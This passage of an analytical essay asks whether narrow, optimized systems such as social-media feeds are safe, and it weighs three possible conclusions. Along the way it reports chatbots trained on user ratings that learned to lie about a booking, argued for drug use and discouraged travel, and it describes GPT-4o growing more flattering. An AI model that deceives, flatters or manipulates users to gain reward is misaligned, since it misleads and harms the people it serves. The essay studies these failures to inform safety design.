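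Flattery may also affect how people get along with one another. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an AI that affirms users' views with one that stays neutral and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges them. Its title gives the main finding, which concerns effects over time. A rating of a chatbot's reply doesn't record how the user's next conversation with a friend goes, so training on such ratings would miss this effect.

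### Three possible conclusions

The strongest conclusion is that narrowness gives no protection. This requires all five premises, plus evidence that a broader system under the same pressure would be no more dangerous. The chatbot experiments suggest it would be more dangerous, since a chatbot trained on ratings learned to lie about a booking and to argue for taking drugs, which ranking software cannot do. The weaker claim that narrowness does not guarantee safety requires only one narrow, strongly optimized feed whose optimization causes some real harm, even if the harm is small and other systems behave differently.

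Another conclusion, close to Drexler's, is that when a system could raise its score by affecting people, a narrow task protects them only if the objective penalizes off-task effects. The conclusion is limited to such systems because a chess engine is harmless without any penalty for its effects on people. It requires a narrow system under strong optimization, and above all it requires the optimization to cause the harm, because otherwise penalizing the harm would not reduce it. Beyond feeds, it extends only to systems that are rewarded for people's reactions, and it doesn't require the effects to be large.

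Meta's test and OpenAI's account both support this version. The chatbot with a small weight on hearts did not start repeating goodbyes, and GPT-4o became more flattering when the reward that had restrained its flattery lost influence. But developers can penalize only the effects they detect. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, a filter that caught lies still let the chatbot discourage people from traveling. A penalty based on complaints would also miss people who are content with a false belief.

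Another possibility is that narrowness limits the kind of harm but not its scale. This conclusion requires that feeds have few kinds of action and that their effects are large in total. It does not require strong optimization, because even a crude ranking would influence a great many people if billions used it. If the claim is only about feeds, it also does not need the premise about other systems. The yearly cost of overusing social media is one example of a large total effect, although ranking causes only part of it and how much is unknown.

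The limit on the kinds of harm a feed can do is looser than it first appears, because the feed can show people anything that somebody has posted. It cannot write a message for one susceptible person. But if the people who post use language models to tailor their messages to each audience, the feed will have more tailored messages to choose from, even if its ranking software stays the same.
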